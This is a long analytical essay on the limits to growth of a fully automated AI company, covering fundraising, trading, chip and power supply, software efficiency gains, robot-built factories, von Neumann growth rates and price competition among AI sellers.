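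Anthropic completed its record sale in the same week as the $4 trillion loss. Investors can therefore become much more selective and still put enormous sums into their favorite company. A fully automated firm with good results might be that company. But if its share price halved, it would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, and it would still have to meet its existing commitments in full. Raising money early and keeping a large reserve, as Anthropic has done, would be safer, though unspent cash adds nothing to production.

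### Could AIs trade their way to wealth?

A company of highly capable AIs might try to make money in financial markets instead of raising it from investors. The best-known precedent is Medallion, a fund run by the investment company Renaissance Technologies. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman reports that the fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years.

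Medallion never came close to that size. Renaissance kept the fund at around $10 billion by paying out profits, because its methods would have earned lower returns with more money. Medallion's total trading profit over the three decades was about $100 billion, less than Anthropic raised in its listing.

The limit arises because large orders move prices. When a fund buys a large number of a company's shares, it pushes the price up and pays more for the rest of its order. Studies of large orders generally find that this cost, as a percentage of the price, rises with the square root of the order's size. A common approximation of the cost is σ × √(Q/V), where σ is the share's typical daily price movement, Q is the size of the order and V is the amount that normally trades in a day.

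Suppose a fund's AI can predict that a share will rise 1%, and the share typically moves 2% a day. An order for 1% of the day's trading costs 0.2%, so the fund keeps most of its gain. An order for 25% costs 1%, which wipes out the gain. The most profitable order, about 11% of the day's trading, costs 0.67% and leaves a profit of 0.33%. A hundred times as much money would not help, because a larger order would earn less in total.

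Better AI could make more predictions, make them more accurately and trade in more markets. The size of its most profitable order grows with the square of the price move it can predict, so predicting moves of 2% instead of 1% would make that order four times as large and the profit eight times as large. But this formula becomes unreliable for orders that large, and other traders would start to copy the AI or refuse to trade with it. Rivals with similar AI would also trade on the same mispriced shares and correct their prices.

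Jane Street, one of the most successful trading companies, had net trading revenue of about $20 billion in 2024. Suppose an AI company could make $66 billion a year from trading, ten times what Medallion would earn from $10 billion at its average return. That is 66 times the capital of a company that started with $1 billion, but it would increase Anthropic's $249 billion of money capital by only 27% in a year. Trading is therefore a plausible way for AIs to get their first few billion dollars without persuading investors, but it could not keep a company of Anthropic's size tripling every year.

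## How fast could it get chips, power and data centers?

A fully automated firm can copy an AI worker in minutes, but every copy needs chips and electricity to run. Its workforce can therefore grow no faster than its number of chips multiplied by the number of workers each chip supports. If it triples its chips in a year and doubles the number of workers each chip supports, its workforce grows sixfold. Money from investors speeds this up only if the firm can find chips to buy.

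### How fast supply is growing

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. It grew about 6× in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips, so growth estimates that start in 2022 are higher. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that this could be a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. As of July, Rubin had not yet added to Nvidia's reported sales.

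The 2.5× is roughly the product of two trends. Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 1.7× a year (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026), and AI chips' performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year (Epoch AI, *Trends in AI*, 2026). If chips kept improving at that rate, spending would have to grow 6.7× a year for new compute to grow 10× a year. AI investment is close to $1 trillion a year, so it would reach about $6.7 trillion after one year and $45 trillion after two, which is more than the world saves in a year.

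Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, by an estimated 4.6× in the year to mid-2026 (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). You's figure covers only new chips, while Li's covers all chips sold so far, but that explains almost none of the gap, because the raw computing power of all those chips grew 2.6×, nearly the same as You's figure.

The two estimates differ because they measure different things. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second with that of Nvidia's H100. But an agent's speed also depends on memory. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's weights and a stored record of everything the agent has processed so far, and they often sit idle while this data arrives. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li therefore also counts memory and the links between chips.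 Newer chips improved more in memory and links than in calculation speed, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

It is unclear how long the 4.6× pace can last. Li expects it to slow, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) projected growth of 3.4× a year for a model of fixed size. Nvidia's own tests are evidence against a slowdown. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Rubin systems running coding agents did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. That is a manufacturer's best case, and most customers will probably gain less, but even a fivefold gain would add a lot of capacity as the new chips arrive.

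### The share limit

A company's share of the world's compute after a year is its old share times the growth factor of its own compute, divided by the growth factor of world supply. The table assumes that a company starts with 10% of the world's usable supply, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and that its compute grows 10× a year.

| | Supply grows 2.5× a year | Supply grows 4.6× a year |
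|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| After one year | 40% | 22% |
| After two years | 160% (impossible) | 47% |
| After three years | | 103% (impossible) |

If the supply of AI chips grew 2.5× a year, the company would need every AI chip in the world after 20 months. If supply grew 4.6× a year, that would take just under three years. With supply growing 2.5× a year, a company growing more slowly, at 5× a year, would have more than three years before it needed every chip, and one growing 3× a year would have more than twelve.

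Even the first year of tenfold growth would be difficult. If the world's supply of chips rose from 100 units to 250, a company growing from 10 units to 100 would need 90 of the 150 new units, or 60%. At average prices, those chips would cost roughly $600 billion, more than twice Anthropic's money capital after its listing, though the company could rent chips and spread the payments over several years.

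If the company could get only half of all new chips each year, its compute would grow 8.5× in the first year, 3.2× in the second and 2.7× in the third. Growth falls quickly toward 2.5× because the company has already taken most of the share it can get.

Other buyers want the chips too. Judging by Epoch AI's proxies, demand for tokens is growing about 10× a year. The hourly price of renting a chip rose roughly 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it for their own products. About 10% of the compute shipped since 2022 has gone to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An American company could not easily use that compute. If only half the world's supply were available at any price, a company that had 10% of the total and grew 10× a year would reach the limit after 14 months instead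 of 20.

Rivals sometimes rent out their chips. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and part of the newer Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. A company that earned much more per chip than the chips' owners did could make many such deals, at least until the owners decided that using the chips themselves was worth more than the rent.

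### How long new supply takes

Making more chips in an existing factory takes months, because each silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps in sequence before packaging and testing. Building a new factory takes years. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024. Similar factories in Taiwan have taken roughly half as long to build.

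Those factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has recently sold around 50 a year. ASML couldn't make many more until its suppliers also expanded, especially Zeiss, which polishes the mirrors. High-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much factory capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, so converting existing lines increases its supply but leaves less memory for phones and laptops. Packaging has been easier to expand, and TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity in both 2024 and 2025.

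Data centers also need power, and in crowded parts of the US a large new customer can wait several years for a grid connection. Many developers therefore want to generate their own electricity, but by 2025 the main makers of large gas turbines had sold much of their production for the next several years.

The table compares typical waits with the shorter waits a company might achieve if it had plenty of money and AI engineers. The typical waits are approximate, and the shorter ones are guesses.

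| Step | Typical wait | Possible wait | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chips in an existing factory | 4–6 months | 3–4 months | Processing steps that must happen in order |
| Adding packaging lines | 12–18 months | 9–12 months | Delivery and testing of machines |
| Building a memory or logic factory | 2–4 years | 1.5–2.5 years | Construction, then tuning the process |
| Getting a lithography machine | 12–18 months | 9–12 months | Making and aligning the optics |
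| Getting a grid connection | 3–7 years | 1–3 years | New lines, transformers and approvals |
| Getting a large gas turbine | 3–5 years | 1–2 years | Casting and machining the parts |
| Building a gigawatt data center | 2 years | 1 year | Construction, cooling and wiring |

Paying more mostly gets a company equipment sooner than other buyers. It could pay another customer for a turbine due next year, but that wouldn't increase the total supply of turbines. It could also buy small gas engines, batteries and solar panels, which are easier to get than large turbines but often cost more or need more land.

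AI management helps most where planning causes the delay. Suppose a two-year project spends eight months on design, contracts and permit applications before work starts. AI engineers might finish their part in a month, and if officials reviewed the applications just as quickly, the project would take 17 months. AI could also coordinate the builders better. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, used to take about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it. It cut that to a few weeks during 2025, without full automation. xAI got the first part of Colossus 1 running in about four months in 2024 by using an empty factory building and bringing in mobile gas turbines.

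The company can order the building, the chips and the power at the same time, so the total wait depends mostly on whichever takes longest. A new chip factory is an exception, because it must be built, fitted with machines and tuned for months before it can supply chips. For the first two years or so, the company would therefore mostly compete for chips from factories that already existed or were under construction. Improving those factories might be the quickest way to increase the supply. If 60% of a factory's chips worked and AI engineers raised this to 90%, the same machines would produce 1.5 times as many usable chips.

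Some suppliers have expanded quickly. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped 65% more of them in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The new chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power it shipped doubled. But Broadcom relies on other companies' factories, so its growth shows how fast one customer can get more of their output, not how fast the industry can expand.

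### The cost and size of data centers

Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is about $32 billion per gigawatt, most of it for chips and other equipment. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost at $50–60 billion per gigawatt.

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years while its power capacity tripled, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. If chips kept improving at this rate, 10× the compute would take 7.5× the power, or about 14 gigawatts. The extra 12 gigawatts would cost about $400 billion at the New Carlisle price and $600–750 billion at Huang's. This would require 11 more sites the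 size of New Carlisle, each with its own land, water and power supply.

The largest site today is Colossus 2, which has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and nearly a gigawatt of power capacity. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since 2024 (3.3× a year), and the record for power capacity every ten months (2.3× a year). Most of a fully automated firm's workers could run at separate sites, so its growth depends more on how many sites it can build at once than on how large any one site is.

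### More work from the same chips

The company could also grow its workforce by using its chips more efficiently. To run a model, the chips first process the whole request, which takes a lot of calculation, and then write the answer one token at a time, which mostly requires fast memory. A common technique processes one customer's request while the chips write another's answer, so that they use their calculation capacity and memory at the same time. In Epoch AI's idealized example, this raises output by about two thirds. Another technique has a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once, which multiplies output by a further 1.6 to 2.

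These gains have a limit as long as the model stays the same. Epoch AI found that real systems achieved about 65% of their chips' theoretical calculating speed and 30% of their memory speed. Perfect software would multiply output by about 1.5 if calculation was the bottleneck and by about 3.3 if memory was. Larger gains would require better models or new chips.

Smaller models give an idea of how large such gains could be. According to Li and Bye, the same projected hardware that could run 33 to 171 million of today's most capable agents could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is 11 to 58 times as many, though each would be less capable. If researchers could make a model of that size as good as the best current ones, the company could expand its workforce more than tenfold without buying more chips.

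### A software intelligence explosion

AI researchers might find such improvements much faster than people do. In a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers make rapid AI progress on a fixed stock of chips, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further.

Improvements also get harder to find, so the process could speed up or slow down. Economists describe this with r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In a simple model where research effort grows in step with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes three months.

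| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to 10× efficiency | Time to 100× efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 27 months | 25 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 months | 34 months |
| 1 | Same time | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 9 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 7 months | 9 months |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and much of the debate is about whether it is. For a first tenfold gain, though, it makes little difference whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. The speed of the first doubling matters more. If that doubling took a year instead of three months, every time in the table would be four times as long.

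Estimates of r vary widely. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Researchers studying the chess program Stockfish found an r of about 0.8, which would mean fading progress, though chess software may be a poor guide to AI research.

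The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million more researchers would help little if they all had to wait for the same computers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data from four AI developers to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute. One version of their model gave 2.58, which would mean researchers could largely replace compute. Another version, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave roughly zero, which would mean extra researchers were almost useless without more compute. Neither result is strong evidence because the data covers so few companies.

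Defenders reply that better researchers would choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the failures early. They also point to recent progress. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, while Epoch AI estimates that the older Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. So better software or data can make up for a smaller training run. But a company may also train small models on the output of large ones, and it would then still need the large ones.

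AI is already doing more of the research. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, valued at the prices customers pay. It doesn't show how much faster the research goes. Research also uses chips that could otherwise serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. If a fully automated firm did the same, it would give up half its possible paid workforce, but a tenfold gain in efficiency would far outweigh that loss.

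### What a tenfold efficiency gain does to the share limit

Suppose the company's software becomes ten times as efficient in the first year. Its workforce grows tenfold on the chips it already has, and its share of the world's compute falls from 10% to 4% because the world's supply grows 2.5×. If efficiency then stops improving and the workforce keeps growing 10× a year, the share rises to 16% after two years and 64% after three. The company would need every chip in the world after 40 months, compared with 20 months without the efficiency gain. If supply grows 4.6× a year instead of 2.5×, the company's share is only 10% after three years, and it doesn't need every chip until almost six years have passed.

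Continuing efficiency gains would matter more. If the world's chip supply grows 2.5× a year and the company's efficiency improves 4× a year, the company can expand its workforce 10× every year with a constant share of the world's chips. If supply grows 4.6× a year, efficiency needs to improve only about 2.2× a year.

Gains that large may already be happening at a fixed level of ability. Roodman estimates that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Cheaper and better chips account for a factor of about 1.5 by raw computing power, or 2.6 if the improvement in agent work is included. The remaining five- to ninefold gain comes from better software and thinner profit margins. The company could use all of that gain to run more workers if it kept their ability the same. AI developers have so far used much of it to run better models for longer on each task.

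Each worker also brings in less money if every company has more workers. At the price elasticity of 1.08 that Demirer and colleagues measured, AI companies' total revenue would rise by only about 19% if they all became ten times as efficient and sold ten times as much work.

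## How fast could it build factories and robots?

People who work at computers earn about $11 trillion a year, a tenth of world output, and competition would probably leave any one seller of AI labor with much less than that. Once a company had won its share of this market, it could keep growing only by making physical goods, such as cars, houses, medicines and machines, or by owning the factories that make them. Running its AI workers would also require someone to produce chips and power. Its growth would therefore come to depend on how fast it could add factories, and on who did the physical work in them.

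### People directed by AI

At first, people would do the physical work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes an early stage in which AI directs human workers. This stage requires better AI but not better robots. A worker might wear a camera and microphone so an AI could follow the job and give advice at each step. AI could also use what it learned from thousands of workers to redesign a factory's processes, or coordinate everyone building a power plant.

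Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2× | A company's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average ones |
| Better-run companies | about 3× | Top companies are about three times as productive as the average one |
| More manual workers | about 2× | People who lose office jobs take physical ones |
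| Total | about 10× | |

A forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could happen within a few years. If it took three years, output would grow about 2.2× a year and then level off, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

The threefold gain from better-run companies is probably too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), part of a study of US industry, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses a figure of about 50% for how much more output a factory at the 90th percentile gets than the average factory from the same inputs. He attributes only a third of the differences between factories to things AI could fix, such as poor management, and the rest to prices, location and errors in the data. On these figures, better management would raise output by 15–20%, and the total gain would be nearly fivefold instead of tenfold.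 This still assumes the extra manual workers have machines to use.

A single company can more than double its physical workforce by hiring from other employers. But if it started with 100,000 physical workers and tripled that number every year, it would have 8.1 million after four years, more than 60% of current US manufacturing employment. AI direction could provide a one-time reduction in the number of workers each factory needs.

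### Robots that build robots

The company would no longer face this limit if robots could do everything its human workers do, including building more robots. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of his study, Binder calculates that such a robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it cost $30,000 to make. This assumes it works all 8,760 hours of the year at $30 an hour, which comes to about $260,000 of work.

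Human-sized robots currently cost more than $100,000, but companies make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering on each. Binder expects mass production to lower the cost because the parts resemble those of a car. Even a $100,000 robot would repay its cost in about five months if it earned $30 an hour. That rate is a less secure assumption, because it is what people charge when robots can't compete with them. If competing robots drove the rate down to $3 an hour, a $30,000 robot would take almost 14 months to repay its cost.

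Even if a robot paid for itself in six weeks, the number of robots could take longer than that to double, because the cost of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. If a $1 billion factory lasts ten years and makes 10,000 robots a year, that charge is $10,000 per robot. But a company that wants to double its factories every year has to cover the full cost of a second factory with one year's robots, or $100,000 per robot. When Forethought corrects for this and adds the extra cost of building quickly, the estimated doubling time rises from five months to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar bring it back down to about a year because AI would replace the expensive engineers and managers who now help to make robots.

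Data on existing factories lead to a similar answer. US manufacturers produce value equal to about half of their physical capital each year, so they could reproduce that capital in about two years if they made nothing else. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. Both estimates are rough, and neither accounts for the industries that supply the steel, copper and electricity.

### The von Neumann growth rate

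The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to include those supplying industries. His method finds the fastest steady growth an economy can reach if it uses all its output to make more means of production.

Suppose an economy has only two goods, steel and machines. In a year, a machine can either make 10 tons of steel or build two new machines, each of which takes 5 tons of steel. If the economy starts with 100 machines, 50 can make 500 tons of steel, which is exactly what the other 50 need to build 100 new machines. The economy ends the year with 200 machines and can double again the next year. Any other split would leave too little steel or too few machines building new ones, so growth would be slower. If a tenth of the original machines wear out during the year, the economy ends with 190, so its growth factor is 1.9×.

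The same principle applies to a real economy with hundreds of goods. The growth rate depends on how much of each good every industry uses, how much equipment it needs and how fast that equipment wears out. The calculation gives the fastest growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it.

### What US production data imply

Binder's study applies this method to government tables of what 398 US industries bought from one another in 2017. It assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that every industry otherwise keeps its existing methods. In the central case, with all plants running day and night as in a wartime emergency, the von Neumann rate is 0.788 a year, continuously compounded. That equals a growth factor of 2.2× a year, or a doubling in about ten and a half months.

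The next table converts Binder's rates into annual growth factors. Each row adds an assumption to those in the rows above it. The middle column allows for maintenance and cooling, and the last column gives a theoretical maximum with no downtime.

| Assumption added | Emergency operation | No downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Labor costs nothing | 2.3× | 4.0× |
| Robots and computers cost money | 2.2× | 3.5× |
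| Mining and fuel need twice as much capital | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| New equipment and buildings take time to become useful | 1.8× | 2.6× |
| People consume part of the output | 1.4× | 1.8× |

The results depend somewhat on what it costs to replace workers. In the most pessimistic case, robots cost ten times as much, AI needs ten times as much compute, and plants keep their current hours. The economy then takes just over two years to double. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, writes that a tenfold rise in these costs would make no significant difference. That seems too strong, since in his tables the rise lengthens the doubling time under emergency operation from ten and a half months to a year and a half.

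Construction delays slow growth because a half-built factory produces nothing. On average, the parts of a building sit idle for only about half the construction time, because builders install some at the start and others just before it opens. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so the average wait was about three months. The table assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Even if the average delays were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the growth factor under emergency operation would be 1.6× a year if mining costs did not rise.

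Delays slow growth more when it would otherwise be faster. In a simple model from Part 3, each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, which become useful after a delay of τ years. The growth rate g then satisfies g = a × e^(−gτ). A six-month delay lowers the annual growth factor from 1.6× to 1.5× if a is 0.5, and from 7.4× to 3.1× if a is 2.

Most metals are plentiful enough for several doublings. Copper and nickel mines would have to use poorer ore, but Binder estimates that this would lower the central rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77. Oil is a bigger problem, because the world has already extracted about half of what it can recover, and building four times today's physical capital would use up most of the rest. With solar power and four hours of battery storage at the costs projected for 2030, the economy would grow 1.6× a year. Nuclear power would allow slightly faster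 growth. A grid that depended on solar alone would need far more than four hours of storage, so the economy would grow more slowly than 1.6× a year.

How much people would consume is hard to predict. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and he expects competition between countries and companies to push reinvestment higher. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories are of little use without extra workers.

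Growth estimates are higher if industries can change their methods. An economy without human workers would need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. It could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of that time as a tiny part of a much larger economy. Some of the best methods might be old, because factories in 1947 used more labor and less machinery. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months, or 2.8× to 8× a year. This estimate includes only methods that companies have already used somewhere. The size of each gain is uncertain, and so is whether the gains can be added together.

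*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* considers how fast production could grow with future technology. A power system cannot multiply faster than it can produce the energy needed to build another like it. Today's solar panels take about a year to produce that much energy, but very thin panels designed to last only one year might take days. Energy production could then double within weeks, though making chips and robots might still take longer. Davidson and Hadshar also expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

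### Why the first doubling takes several years

An economy can reach the von Neumann rate only with the right mix of industries, and today's economy has a very different one. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output but would be 17% of the fastest-growing economy's output. Construction would rise from 5% to 20%, and basic metals from under 1% to 7%.

The two-good economy's growth depends on its mix of machines. If 80 of its 100 machines make steel, 20 build machines, and none can be converted, the 20 builders make 40 new machines in the first year and leave 600 tons of steel unused. The economy grows only 40% that year. If all 40 new machines are then used to build machines, it grows 86% in the second year.

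*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* divides today's US economy into 71 industries and calculates the fastest it could grow while keeping people's consumption at its present level. It measures growth by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital. The table gives the number of years after full automation.

| | Twice today's energy | Four times | Eight times |
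|---|---|---|---|
| Plants keep their current hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Emergency operation | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These times leave out construction delays. With an average delay of six months, emergency operation, and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, an average growth rate of 17% a year. The second takes another 2.3 years. So even under full automation, the economy would grow much more slowly than the headline rate for several years.

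The calculation also assumes that a planner makes every investment at the right time and that there are enough working robots to start with. Real investors would make mistakes and compete for the same machines. But companies may build many of the necessary factories before full automation arrives, as they are already doing with data centers.

### Are advanced chips the bottleneck?

An average over hundreds of industries can hide a shortage in one of them. In an online discussion of the study, a critic argued that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the hardest part, since more money may not overcome long waits in such a complex industry. The shortage might appear only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that higher chip production could make up for long waits. He acknowledged he had not studied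 chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a broader industry.

Binder's answer depends on how much compute an AI worker needs. In the central case, one server with eight chips replaces about 130 workers, and data centers make up only 0.5% of output. The hardware for one worker, including its share of the data center, costs about $3,300. This case assumes that an AI needs 10^15 calculations a second to match a human brain, but plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If an AI worker needed a hundred times as much compute, its hardware would cost about $330,000, and chips would be a major part of the economy.

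A Samsung engineer argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that AI would speed up chip production only slightly. Even with capable humanoid robots and AI that can do all office work at ten times human speed, the engineer estimates that growth in advanced chip production would rise from 14% a year to about 17–18% over the next two to three years.

The reasons are mostly physical. A change at step 50 of making a wafer may cause a defect at step 350 that nobody could have predicted. Engineers therefore have to spend months making real wafers, then find the faults and try again. Robots would help little, because the most advanced factories already run without people except for maintenance and repairs. The engineer calls the 20–30% improvement in growth "ultimately a guess", but knows about the delays from direct experience.

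Even if chip factories grow slowly, AI labor can grow much faster. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year because designs improve and AI takes a larger share of factory output. The supply of chips may also be enough at first. In Binder's transition, the economy has about 20 million robots after four years, fewer than the 33 to 171 million agents that Epoch AI thinks the chips made through 2027 could run at once. If controlling a robot takes about as much compute as running one of those agents, a shortage of chips would not prevent the first doubling, though office work would compete for them. By the fourth doubling, the economy would need several times as many chips for its robots, and the critic's worry would be much more serious.

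### Why most economists expect far less

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth at about even by the end of this century, and warn against high confidence either way.

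Their main argument is that AI makes it possible to multiply workers along with machines. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, explains that doubling every input should double output, because a company can set up an identical copy of what it already has. More output also pays for more research. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate if 1% more machines and AI workers raised output by more than 0.68%, even though new ideas keep getting harder to find. Even without new technology, growth could exceed 30% a year if the hardware to replace a worker cost $15,000 and the economy invested about a fifth of its output.

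They are also less worried about weak links than Jones and Tonetti. If machines do 90% of tasks almost for free and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a tenfold rise in output. Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold rise because they assume all the workers and equipment move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. That assumption is reasonable over decades, when people can retrain, but an accountant can't become an electrician in a month. Erdil and Besiroglu take other objections more seriously, including shortages of land and energy, and think it unlikely but possible that regulation would prevent explosive growth.

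Most economists expect far slower growth than in Binder's automated economy, which grows 38% a year even at the slowest rate in the table of growth factors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026, and their typical forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run companies as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do every task in autonomous factories. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was 3.5% a year.

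Some of the economists pointed out that power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build. That can explain a slow start but not slow growth until 2050, since Binder's estimates already include building delays. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation will not happen. The survey casts doubt on this, because its fast scenario includes robots that can do all factory work. But the scenario doesn't specify how many robots there are, and the economists may expect companies to adopt them slowly. Their other reasons for slow growth include aging populations, trade wars and political instability.

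Part of the gap arises because Binder counts physical output, while the other side measures GDP, which depends on prices. If robots made machines a hundred times cheaper, a huge increase in the number of machines could add much less to GDP. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair criticism of the analyses as forecasts, but it matters less when they are used to estimate the maximum possible growth rate.

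### How a company differs from an economy

A small company can grow much faster than the von Neumann rate because it can buy what it needs from others, while an economy has to make almost everything itself. The company can buy a working factory in months, often with trained staff, and leave the slowest steps to its suppliers. Electricity limits the whole economy in Binder's transition, but a company with a few factories can usually get more power from the grid.

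Existing buildings and machines can therefore speed up a company's growth much more than an economy's. Part 2 estimates that converting them to new uses would bring forward the economy's first doubling by a few months at most, because most of them are homes or already produce things people need. But a company can double its own capital by buying a competitor's factory, even though the total number of factories stays the same.

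A simple model in Part 2 suggests that the company might need little outside money. In the model, robots do all the work in a group of factories, which receive a share of the country's output each year and reinvest everything they produce. If the factories receive 13% of GDP, they produce as much as the rest of the economy after about five years. If they receive only 0.1%, they take about twelve. In the US, 0.1% of GDP is roughly $30 billion a year, which Anthropic's $249 billion of money capital could cover for eight years. Such factories do not exist yet, and the model assumes they have the right mix of industries from the start.

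The advantage of buying from others fades as the company grows. To see how quickly, suppose the world makes enough new machines each year to add 20% to its stock, and none wear out.

| Company's share of the world's machines | Share of the year's new machines it needs to triple | Share it needs to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 50% | 225% (impossible) |
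| 10% | 100% | 450% (impossible) |

Prices would rise well before the company needed every new machine. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. The company could also buy used factories, but the remaining owners would raise their prices as they saw how much the company earned from the factories it had bought. Suppliers and factory sellers would then receive much of the profit the company had planned to reinvest.

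A large company would therefore have to make most of its own machines, and its capital could then grow much faster than its revenue. A small carmaker can buy machines with the money it makes from selling cars. A carmaker that needs more machines than suppliers can sell it has to build them in its own factories, which then make fewer cars for customers.

A company has no population to support, so the growth rates that assume no consumption fit it better, though it still has to pay wages, taxes and perhaps dividends. With today's production methods and robots that can do all physical work, its maximum growth would be about 1.8× to 2.6× a year. It could grow that fast only if it already had the right mix of mines, steel mills, power plants and machine shops. A company that had mostly bought car plants and warehouses would first have to spend years building the rest.

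## What would rivals with similar AI do to its growth?

Competitors would limit the company's growth further, on top of the limits on customers, finance, chips and factories, because cheap cognitive labor makes a company rich only while others lack it. If only one company can do an accountant's work with $2 of compute an hour, it can charge almost as much as an accountant does. Once a second company can do the same, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, and the price falls toward the cost of the compute.

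### From one seller to two

Suppose human accountants cost $50 an hour. Employers would buy a billion hours of AI accounting a year at $45 an hour, and more at lower prices. In the last column, the world has enough chips for only 1.2 billion hours a year.

| | One seller | Two sellers, plenty of chips | Two sellers, scarce chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $45 | $3 | $30 |
| Hours sold | 1 billion | 2 billion | 1.2 billion |
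| Total revenue | $45 billion | $6 billion | $36 billion |
| Compute cost per hour | $2 | $2 | $29 |
| Sellers' combined profit | $43 billion | $2 billion | $1.2 billion |

When chips are plentiful, the second seller's arrival eliminates 95% of the profit, and employers receive most of the gain. When chips are scarce, employers still pay $30 an hour, but both sellers keep bidding for more chips as long as an hour of work earns more than the chips cost. This raises the rental price to $29, so the chip owners collect nearly all the profit.

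Two sellers would not always compete this hard. A company with only enough chips for half the market would gain little by cutting its price, because it couldn't serve the extra customers. A company that owned its chips would also keep the profit from their scarcity.

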